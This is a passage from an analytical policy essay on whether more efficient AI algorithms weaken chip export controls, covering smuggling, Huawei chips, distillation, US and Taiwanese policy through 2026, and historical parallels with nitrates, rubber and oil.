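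Smuggling seems to have become important only after the legal supply was cut off. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when buyers could still get H800s legally. By mid-2024 reporters at The Information had interviewed members of eight networks trading in H100s. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, a plausible but rough figure, the servers would contain some 60,000 chips, or 30 times as many as the cluster that trained V3. One alleged scheme could therefore equip a leading Chinese developer, though it would add little to the national total.

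Renting is harder to measure, and nobody has published a reliable count of the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. In early 2025 Chinese companies could lawfully use restricted chips through foreign cloud providers, as both Brookings and Heim and Huang pointed out. Qi describes later American efforts to limit this. Models trained this way still depend on chips from TSMC and Nvidia, so renting gets around the controls without removing the chokepoint.

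### Huawei's output

Huawei could eventually remove that dependence, and it has made more progress in inference than in training. Kumar and Sahu report that DeepSeek and Huawei worked together before V4's launch so that the model would run on Huawei's Ascend 950, which beats the H20 at inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips, according to the state-run Global Times (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

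Training is harder because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly. Chips in a large cluster spend up to 50 per cent of their time on communication, according to Kumar and Sahu, and Chinese clusters have slower links than Nvidia's. The Shenzhen government says that 1,000 Ascend 910C chips carried out V4's post-training (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But post-training took less than 0.2 per cent of the total chip time for V3, though it takes much more for newer models.

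The other limit is the number of chips available. Harithas projected 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. Some of the Ascend supply came from TSMC, which made at least hundreds of thousands of the chips' silicon pieces for Huawei in breach of the controls, according to Lin and Heim. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, but Kumar and Sahu report that only about 20 per cent of its 5-nanometre output works. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has roughly three times the processing power of an Ascend 950.

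DeepSeek still "cannot buy the compute it needs", Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, though they expect it to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. Chinese officials have caused part of the shortage by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H200, even though Washington now permits its sale.

### Learning from American models

Distillation would let Chinese developers benefit from American compute without owning any of it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Allen finds the evidence strong, partly because early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. That answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could also learn it from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online.

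In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September it reported a larger campaign. The attributions are Anthropic's own, and Qi notes that the Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed the details.

At 10,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would contain 160 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. They would be useful mainly in post-training, where a record of how a strong model explores a codebase, tests a fix and recovers from a mistake can replace a lot of compute-intensive trial and error. Distillation on this scale could therefore improve a model that a developer had already pre-trained, but the developer would still need the chips for pre-training.

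The Decoder connects Kimi K3's poor cyber results to an accusation by the American science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Under this explanation, a distilled model is weakest at skills the original model refuses to demonstrate. The results fit this explanation, but they could also mean that Moonshot had too little compute to train those skills itself.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

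Several of these explanations are probably true at once, so the useful question is how much each contributes. They make different predictions:

| If the small gap came mainly from | researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Chinese models need clearly less compute than American models with the same score and release date |
| Stockpiles | the lag grows as the old chips fall further behind new ones |
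| Smuggling and rental | the lag grows when enforcement tightens, and records place Chinese training runs on chips that China could not lawfully import |
| Huawei chips | a Chinese developer can pre-train a near-frontier model on them alone |
| Distillation | Chinese models do worst on private tests and on skills that American models withhold, and the lag grows when American companies block access |

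The best available way to compare efficiency is by price. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability. V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Prices include profit margins and reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it. Still, if chip scarcity had given Chinese developers far better methods, V4 should have been cheaper by a larger and more consistent amount.

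American companies had begun to restrict access to their models by the autumn of 2026, which might have shown how much distillation helps Chinese developers. But Artificial Analysis changed its index at almost the same time, and American developers may also have sped up for unrelated reasons. Qi cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because the company now uses AI for much of its research. Repeating one fixed set of private tests on each new Chinese and American model would avoid the problem of the changed index, but would not account for the possible American speed-up.

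A cleaner test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If V5 arrives on time and stays within about eight months of the frontier on private tests, China will have shown that it can pre-train a strong model without Nvidia. To show how much of that was due to efficiency, DeepSeek would also have to publish the chip-hours used, as it did for V3, and say how much of the training data came from other companies' models.

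## Have governments acted as if chips matter less?

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave governments a public reason to believe that AI would need fewer chips. President Donald Trump welcomed the news and said that companies might now spend less and get the same result. Officials who concluded that chips matter less would have had grounds to relax export controls or stop paying to move chip factories to their own countries. The United States has relaxed its controls several times since then. The table lists the main American decisions, most of which came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls.

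| Date | Decision | Effect on controls | Reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Security |
| April 2025 | Licences required to sell Nvidia's H20 in China | Tighter | Risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | BIS drops the Diffusion Rule | Looser | Burden on companies, harm to relations with allies |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology; a share of revenue |
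| November 2025 | One-year suspension of wider controls on affiliates of listed companies | Looser | Trade truce with China |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser, with conditions | American leadership in AI; a fee for the government |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies abroad | Unchanged | Questions from exporters |
| November 2026 | Rule on overseas data centres | Tighter | Security |

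None of these reasons is that better algorithms had made chips less important, but a government can also have unstated reasons for loosening a control.

### Dropping a worldwide licence system

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, shortly before DeepSeek made headlines. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and would also have controlled exports of some models' parameters. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

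Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the decision as coming amid protests from industry and American allies. BIS objected that the rule would burden American companies and treat dozens of friendly countries as second-class. Both complaints depend on foreign buyers badly wanting American chips. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, which suggests it did not think advanced chips were losing their importance.

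BIS did not formally withdraw the Diffusion Rule until November 2026. The withdrawal also ended the control on model parameters, so the United States gave up a control on finished models while keeping its controls on the chips used to produce them.

### Selling older chips to China

Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, drew a different lesson from DeepSeek than the president had, telling senators in late January 2025 that the company had got round the controls to obtain Nvidia chips and that this had to end. In April the government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China. It changed course in July, when Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough chips to make them dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

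The next relaxation covered a much stronger chip, the H200. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but now it would judge each application separately. The change applies to chips below two limits, one on memory speed and one on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The TPP limit is 21,000, and an H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

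BIS justified the change by citing the need to preserve American leadership in AI, and it attached conditions. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay chips for American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Sales of a chip to China cannot exceed half of its sales in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. BIS wrote that these conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The condition on factory capacity suggests that the US government thinks chips are scarce and its lead in them is worth protecting.

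For several months the policy produced few sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H200, and earlier in 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from its licences. In November, however, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter from late July to 25 October, which came after those earlier statements. That figure covers all licensed products of the Hopper generation, including the H20 as well as the H200, so it does not show exactly how many H200s China received.

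At roughly $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, with computing power equal to 3 to 4 per cent of what China already had. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion that NVIDIA took in that quarter. If the 25 per cent fee applied to all of it, the government earned about $600 million, which is small compared with the military and economic stakes that officials usually mention.

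Nvidia announced at the same time that the shipments had stopped. Its forecast for the next quarter includes no licensed Hopper sales to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) linked the halt to growing scrutiny of the company's Chinese business. Washington, Beijing or Nvidia's own lawyers could have caused it. Nothing suggests that Chinese developers had stopped wanting the chips.

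### Data centres outside China

Since November 2023, the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into its own worldwide system, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. The guidance changed no policy, but it left existing data centres free to keep operating for now.

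The requirement covered sales of chips, but foreign companies that owned chips could still rent them to Chinese customers. BIS closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that the restrictions will make it harder for these companies to "train advanced SI models" (SI, or Super Intelligence, is the Trump administration's official name for AI). BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. It also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,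 because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on.

The rule's stated purpose is denial, and the threats it lists range from weapons of mass destruction to cyber-espionage. Domestic politics probably affected the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to the company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce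 regulation. The episode suggests that bargaining with China delayed a restriction that security officials wanted, and that a scandal ended the delay.

Efficiency gains could weaken the rule, though its explanation does not mention them. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies when a data centre supplies the restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so 760 chips of that class would need about five months to repeat the run. With algorithms three times as efficient, they would need about seven weeks. If BIS leaves the threshold alone, Chinese companies will be able to train better models just below it every year. The rule limits inference less tightly, because a company can spread inference over many small sites.

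### Taiwan's laws and America's factories

Most of the chips that Washington wants to control come from Taiwan, where selling them to China without American permission is not itself a crime. Taiwanese prosecutors have had to rely on other offences, and when they first detained suspected chip smugglers, in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents. The following month, The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that officials were considering controls on sales to every customer in China, which would let prosecutors charge smugglers directly. Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) reported that by November the economy ministry planned to align its rules with the American rule covering foreign goods made with American technology.

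Taiwan made these plans as part of trade negotiations with the United States, so they are better evidence of how much Washington values denial than of how much Taipei does. Taiwan has been cautious about using its own chip exports to pressure other countries. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there, but reversed the decision after two days.

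American efforts to bring chip production home have kept growing since DeepSeek's success. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion in March 2025, about five weeks after the stock market shock. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) put the figure at $265 billion by September 2026. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, paid for largely with subsidies that Congress had approved in 2022. Taiwan agreed in 2026 to invest more in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and Lutnick has threatened tariffs on chip companies that do not manufacture there. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese packaging company ASE, said about producing abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that." The European Union is also courting Taiwanese investment.

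A factory takes years to build and runs for decades, so these commitments are better evidence of what officials expect than a licensing decision, which they can reverse in a month. But the commitments would also make sense for a government with no particular view about AI, because chips made in Arizona also go into phones and weapons, and tariffs and factory jobs are popular in themselves.

### Why Beijing turned chips away

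The strongest apparent evidence that chips have lost value comes from China. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In 2026 officials discouraged purchases of the H200. A government might take these steps if it believed its developers could manage without good chips.

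But Beijing is also spending heavily to make such chips. In 2024, before DeepSeek's success, it set up a third national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Restricting foreign chips gives Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers a guaranteed market, which helps them pay for better products, but it also leaves developers such as DeepSeek without all the compute they want. That tradeoff makes sense if Beijing expects to need a great many chips in future and fears that Washington will cut off the supply. So China's refusals are evidence that it places a high value on having its own supply, but weak evidence about whether it needs fewer chips.

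China has also started to guard AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. If algorithms were replacing chips as the source of national advantage, states would probably start protecting algorithms, and the Chinese draft fits that pattern better than any American measure does. However, the draft exempts technology that is already public, which would include the methods DeepSeek published with V3.

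### What policy can reveal about value

Throughout these changes, Washington has continued to ban sales of its most advanced chips to China. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's newest chips when BIS opened the way for sales, and by November 2026 Nvidia was shipping chips two generations newer than the H200. American officials therefore traded access to older chips for money, influence over Chinese developers or calm in the trade dispute. They also made a concession on which companies the controls cover. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended wider limits on affiliates of listed companies during a truce in which China suspended some of its mineral controls.

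This record shows what officials believed, and they could be wrong. They would also have chosen the same policies if chips had become somewhat less valuable but were still worth controlling. If efficiency gains had cut the strategic value of a chip lead by a fifth, for example, no one could detect that from decisions as coarse as whether to license the H200.

Tighter rules are equally hard to interpret. A government might tighten because it values chips more, because it has discovered a leak, or because each smuggled chip is now more useful. In the last case, efficiency would cause the tightening, and the controls would be getting harder to maintain even as the government called them more important. No one can observe what Washington would have done without DeepSeek, and it might have tightened sooner.

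The record does count against the prediction that governments would compete less over chips after a public demonstration of efficiency. In the almost two years since, governments have relaxed controls either with fees, quotas or trade concessions attached, or after complaints from companies and allies, while spending on factories has increased. Officials who thought chips mattered less would have had little reason to charge so much for access to them.

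### Counting chips to enforce limits on AI

Some researchers also want governments to control chips to enforce an international agreement that limits AI development. Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that large numbers of chips are easy to detect, governments can keep them from people who break the rules, and inspectors can count them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Because so few companies make advanced chips, it is also possible to record where new ones go. Bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to prevent diversion, and a similar register could help verify an agreement.

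In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspections might work. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the saved records came from a permitted training run. To cheat, a developer would have to hide its chips from the register or fake a training history.

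Proponents generally accept that better algorithms erode this kind of enforcement. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among its limitations. In 2025, a group at MIRI that includes Scher, who produced the 60-fold estimate of catch-up progress, proposed a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, since otherwise the same training limit would permit more capable models each year.

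Scher's figures show how quickly that could happen. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the proposed limit. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, a legal training run could match it after about 15 months, or six months at Scher's median rate of 16-fold a year. Small clusters would become a problem too. Sixteen H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed for a year perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, roughly what Scher expected a developer to need by September 2026 to match that model.

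These calculations assume that efficiency would keep rising at its recent pace under an agreement, which is doubtful because developers would have no very large training runs in which to find new gains and no stronger models to copy. However, the restrictions on research would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, because a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers. Governments that want to use chips in this way therefore have a reason to agree on limits early, while a forbidden training run still needs so many chips that inspectors could find it.

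## What happened to earlier strategic resources when less was needed?

Governments have had just under two years to react to DeepSeek, which is a short time to revise chip policy. Older strategic resources have longer records. States fought wars partly over nitrates, rubber and oil, and later found ways to need less of them.

A state can need less of a resource by using it more efficiently, as when a car goes further on a litre of petrol, or by substituting something else, such as an electric car. Better algorithms are a gain in efficiency because a developer still needs chips, but fewer of them. A good Chinese chip made without Taiwanese factories would be a substitute. If past resources lost their strategic value mainly through substitution, better algorithms alone may weaken chokepoints less than their rapid improvement suggests.

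### Nitrates

In the nineteenth century, farmers used nitrates as fertilizer and armies used them in explosives. The richest deposits lay in the Atacama Desert, where Chile, Bolivia and Peru had competing interests. An 1874 treaty fixed the border between Chile and Bolivia and limited the taxes Bolivia could charge Chilean mining companies. In 1878 Bolivia demanded a new tax from one of these companies and, when it refused to pay, moved to seize and auction its property. Chile landed 500 soldiers at the port of Antofagasta on 14 February 1879 and occupied it without a fight. Peru, Bolivia's ally, soon entered the war.

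Chile won the War of the Pacific, which ended in 1884, and took Peru's nitrate province of Tarapacá and Bolivia's entire coast. Few wars have had so much to do with a mineral, though borders and regional rivalry also contributed. For several decades, export taxes on nitrates supplied around half of the Chilean government's revenue.

Germany was one of the largest buyers of Chilean nitrate and the most exposed, because the British navy could close the sea route. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air could combine with hydrogen to form ammonia. Carl Bosch scaled up the process for the company BASF, which opened the first industrial plant in 1913. The process needed a lot of coal, which Germany had. After Britain's blockade cut off Chilean supplies in 1914, Germany turned its ammonia into nitric acid, the raw material for explosives, and fought on until 1918.

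Other countries built synthetic nitrogen plants after the First World War, and Chile lost its hold on the market. Its exports collapsed in the early 1930s, partly because of the Depression, even though its producers had adopted a cheaper way of extracting nitrate from the ore. The world went on to use far more nitrogen fertiliser than before. Control of Chile's nitrate desert lost its strategic value because manufacturers had another source of nitrogen, and more efficient use of nitrates played almost no part.

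### Rubber

Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in early 1942 and gained control of most of the world's natural rubber. The United States had less than two years' supply. The US government rationed tyres, imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and extended petrol rationing to the whole country, mainly to save rubber. These measures made the stockpile last longer, but armies and factories would still have run out of rubber.

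Synthetic rubber solved the wartime shortage. American output was about 8,000 tons in 1941, 22,000 in 1942, 230,000 in 1943, 760,000 in 1944 and 820,000 in 1945, when it exceeded the country's normal annual rubber use before the war. Canada set up a state company in 1942, which produced about 3,300 tons a month from late 1943.

The programme was fast because chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber. German companies had developed the main type, Buna-S, and American licensees held the patents. The US government paid for the factories. Producers could make the rubber from petroleum, and the United States was then the world's largest oil producer, so the country came to depend on a domestic resource instead of Asian plantations.

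Synthetic rubber never completely replaced natural rubber, which is still used heavily in aircraft and heavy lorry tyres. Most natural rubber still comes from South-East Asia, and the world uses much more of it than in 1941. Yet governments no longer plan wars around the plantations. A resource loses much of its strategic value once a substitute is good enough to get a country through an emergency, even if total use of the resource keeps growing.

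### Coal and the change to oil

Before the First World War, the Royal Navy ran on coal. Britain mined plenty of it and maintained coaling stations along the world's sea routes. Oil-fired ships could go faster and further because oil holds more energy per ton. They also needed fewer stokers and could refuel at sea. Britain began building battleships that ran only on oil in 1912, and other navies followed. The coaling stations lost most of their military value within about two decades. World coal use kept rising, as Jevons had predicted for Britain, although industrial growth contributed at least as much to the rise as better engines did.

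Switching from coal to oil made Britain less secure in one respect, because it had almost no oil of its own. In 1914 the British government bought a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which produced oil in what is now Iran. Rosemary Kelanic's *Black Gold and Blackmail* (2020) devotes a chapter to Britain's vulnerability over oil and its conquest of Mesopotamia, now Iraq. The better technology had shifted strategic importance from Welsh mines and coaling stations to the Persian Gulf.

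### Japan's decision in 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought roughly four fifths of its oil from the United States. The United States restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940, hoping to restrain Japan without fighting it. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials then refused to release money for oil, which turned the freeze into a full embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined it.

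Japan now had enough oil for perhaps 18 months to two years of war, and every month of talks used up some of it. The United States would resume trade only if Japan gave up its conquests in China and Indochina, which the army refused to do. The alternative was to take the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Expecting the United States to intervene, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December to protect the advance.

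The embargo helped turn Japan's existing ambitions in Asia into a war with the United States, and Japan's dwindling oil stocks determined the timing. This outcome depended on several conditions holding together. The embargo was almost complete, Japan's synthetic oil programme had fallen far short of its targets, its army could reach a replacement supply, and its leaders would not accept the terms for lifting the embargo.

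Greater efficiency would only have given Japan more time. If it had needed half as much oil, an 18-month stock would have lasted three years, but it would still have run out. The extra time might have mattered, though, because German armies stalled outside Moscow in the week of Pearl Harbor. If Japan had been able to wait until 1943, it might have been less confident that it was joining the winning side.

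Capturing oilfields did not solve Japan's problem either. Its engineers got the fields working again, but American submarines sank so many tankers that well under half of the oil reached Japan.

### Do states fight for resources?

Researchers disagree about how far oil explains wars like Japan's. Kelanic starts from a puzzle, which is that great powers fear being cut off from oil even though a worldwide market makes oil sanctions very hard to enforce. According to a review by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Kelanic's explanation rests on two quantities. One is the petroleum deficit, meaning the gap between what a state needs and what it can produce at home. The other is how easily an enemy could block its imports. Together they determine how vulnerable the state is, and more vulnerable states choose more costly protection:

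| Strategy | Example of a measure |
|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Stockpiling oil |
| Indirect control | An alliance with an oil-producing state |
| Direct control | Annexing an oil-producing state |

Kelanic tested the theory on 11 full cases from Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan. Japan in 1941 is an extreme example of direct control, while Germany in the early Nazi years relied on oil alliances and on conserving fuel at home.

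In this theory, efficiency can make a war of conquest less likely by shrinking a state's petroleum deficit. A state that would otherwise have seized territory may then settle for a stockpile or an ally. But efficiency does not reduce an enemy's ability to block the remaining imports.

In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Emily Meierding re-examined a century of conflicts and concluded that countries do not start major wars to acquire oil. An invading country has to pay for the invasion and the occupation, other states may retaliate, and oil companies may refuse to work with the conqueror. Meierding finds that these obstacles deter even the most powerful countries, which at most spar mildly over oil.

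In the book's chapter *Searching for Classic Oil Wars* and those around it, Meierding sorts the apparent counterexamples into groups. The Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay and the Iran–Iraq War are red herrings, the Falklands dispute is an oil spat, and Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait is an oil gambit. The Second World War contained oil campaigns, which were operations to capture oilfields within a war that had begun for other reasons. In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, a short article on the South China Sea, Meierding (2020) applied the same reasoning to Chinese ships harassing Vietnamese and Malaysian drilling rigs, and judged that the states involved were unlikely to escalate.

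Meierding and Kelanic disagree more about how to classify the events of 1941 than about the facts. Japan wanted the oil to continue a war it was already fighting, so the attack fails Meierding's test for a war about oil. But Japan attacked when and where it did because it feared running out, as Kelanic's theory predicts. Kelanic's question, whether a state that needed less oil would have behaved differently, is more useful for judging the effect of efficiency.

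A statistical study summarised by Poliscidata, a site for political science students and researchers, found that states with more oil in absolute terms, and states that depend more on oil, were more likely to get into militarised disputes, and that those disputes were more intense. Oil production per person made no difference. The findings are less comforting than Meierding's account of frequent minor conflicts and few wars for conquest, but they are consistent with it, because a militarised dispute can be as small as a threat or a clash between patrol boats. The study's suggested explanations include states spending their oil money on weapons and foreign powers intervening in civil wars. More efficient use of oil would reduce these risks only if it cut the oil revenue or dependence behind them.

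### Fifty years of using less oil

Oil provides the best historical record for comparing efficiency with military policy. In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and other supporters of Israel, and the price quadrupled. *Is Hindsight 20/20?* (Bousso, 2026) describes how importers responded with efficiency and substitution at once. American drivers bought smaller cars, Washington set fuel economy standards, and heavy industry moved from fuel oil to coal and gas. Western countries also developed their own oilfields, especially offshore, and in 1974 founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) to coordinate emergency stocks.

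Rühl and Erker (2021), in *Oil Intensity*, found that the world used a little less than one barrel of oil for every $1,000 of economic output in 1973 and 0.43 barrels in 2019, a fall of 56 per cent. Since 1984 the figure has dropped by just under 0.01 barrels every year, whatever happened to prices or politics. But output grew faster than efficiency improved, so total oil use still rose by about three quarters between 1973 and 2019.

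The table shows this trend alongside American military commitments in the Persian Gulf. The oil figures for 1984 to 2003 and for 2026 are approximated from the straight-line trend.

| Year | Oil per $1,000 of world output | American commitment in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Just under 1 barrel | A few ships; Washington relied on Iran and Saudi Arabia to keep order |
| 1984 | About 0.8 | Central Command, founded the year before to run operations in the region |
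| 1991 | About 0.7 | More than 500,000 troops in the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait |
| 2003 | About 0.6 | Invasion and occupation of Iraq |
| 2019 | 0.43 | Permanent bases and a fleet headquarters in Bahrain |
| 2026 | About 0.4 | War with Iran and naval escorts in the Strait of Hormuz |

American commitments in the Persian Gulf grew even as each dollar of output needed less oil. The turning point came in January 1980, when President Jimmy Carter promised to repel any outside attempt to control the Gulf, by force if necessary. The Iranian Revolution had just removed Washington's main partner there, and the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan. Carter's promise was partly meant to keep a hostile power from controlling the Gulf and threatening every oil importer.

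Efficiency could hardly have reversed this policy while the United States still imported much of its oil. According to the Boston Fed's *Reassessing the U.S. Economy's Vulnerability to Oil Shocks*, net imports met about two fifths of American oil consumption in the 1970s and at least a third from the mid-1980s through the 2000s. Over the same decades, the country reduced the oil it used per dollar of output, which is now less than a third of its 1970s level. The import share fell quickly only after about 2010, when companies began extracting large amounts of oil from shale by fracturing the rock. The United States became a net exporter of oil and oil products in 2019.

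### What shale added

Kilian, Plante and Richter, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, have tried to separate the effects of needing less oil from those of producing more of it. In *U.S. economy less vulnerable to geopolitical oil price shocks than in the past*, they built a model of the United States and the rest of the world, matched first to data for 1980 and then to data for 2024. They then removed 15 per cent of the world's oil supply, about as much as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz removed in 2026. Annualised American growth fell by 5.6 percentage points in the 1980 version and by 0.3 in the 2024 version.

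The two biggest changes were that spending on oil fell from nearly 8 per cent of American output in 1980 to 3 per cent in 2024, and that the country went from a large oil importer to a small exporter. Kilian and colleagues reset oil spending and oil trade to their 1980 values, separately and then together.

| Oil's share of spending | Oil trade balance | Fall in American growth (percentage points) |
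|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2024 | 0.3 |
| 1980 | 2024 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 1980 | 1.3 |
| 1980 | 1980 | 5.1 |

The third row roughly describes a United States that learned to use less oil but never developed shale. Its loss is about a quarter of the 5.1 points in the last row. A country that developed shale but kept its old spending habits, as in the second row, would lose about a seventh of the 5.1 points. Either change alone would have removed most of the danger. The two effects can be separated only roughly, because the share of spending depends on the price of oil as well as on efficiency, and a country that burns less oil also imports less.

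Efficiency matters more in these results than in the histories of nitrates and rubber. The results also depend on a model, since no disruption before 2026 had come near 15 per cent. Past data show a change in the same direction. Brookings' *Why oil price spikes no longer guarantee a recession* presents work by Diego Känzig, James Stock and Luca Zanotti, who found that the link between oil price spikes and American recessions weakened as the country became a net exporter. The effect of oil shocks on inflation has faded less. The Boston Fed estimates that a 33 per cent shock used to add about 2.2 percentage points to inflation over the following year and now adds about 1.5, though both estimates are uncertain.

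### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The US-Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested these estimates. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The shortfall was more than twice the peak shortfall of the 1973 crisis, according to Kilian and colleagues, but the price shock was only about half as large, according to the Boston Fed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations* reported in August that the International Monetary Fund still expected the world economy to grow by 3 per cent that year.

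Efficiency was only one of the reasons. The same article also lists a market that was well supplied before the war, the release of some 273 million barrels of emergency stocks, pipelines that bypass the strait, and American shale. It gives most weight to falling demand, especially in China, which cut its seaborne crude imports by more than five million barrels a day, or over 40 per cent, from the pre-war level. Bousso judged in June that this cut and the use of stockpiles could not be sustained, and that the market might have reached a breaking point if the strait had stayed closed. Shipping resumed that month, but Iranian attacks continued into the autumn.

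The harm fell mainly on other countries. In the Dallas model, the same loss of supply reduces growth in the rest of the world by 1.7 percentage points, about six times as much as in the United States. Asian importers adopted four-day working weeks and limited travel, and fuel prices in Nigeria rose by nearly 50 per cent.

The United States did not leave the Gulf to others, even though it was less economically exposed there than ever. Seven months into the war, Kelanic put the share of the US Navy committed to the strait at 30 per cent. Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026), an Associated Press report, described tankers crossing at night under American protection in December, with Gulf exports at about 80 per cent of their pre-war level and prices about 30 per cent higher.

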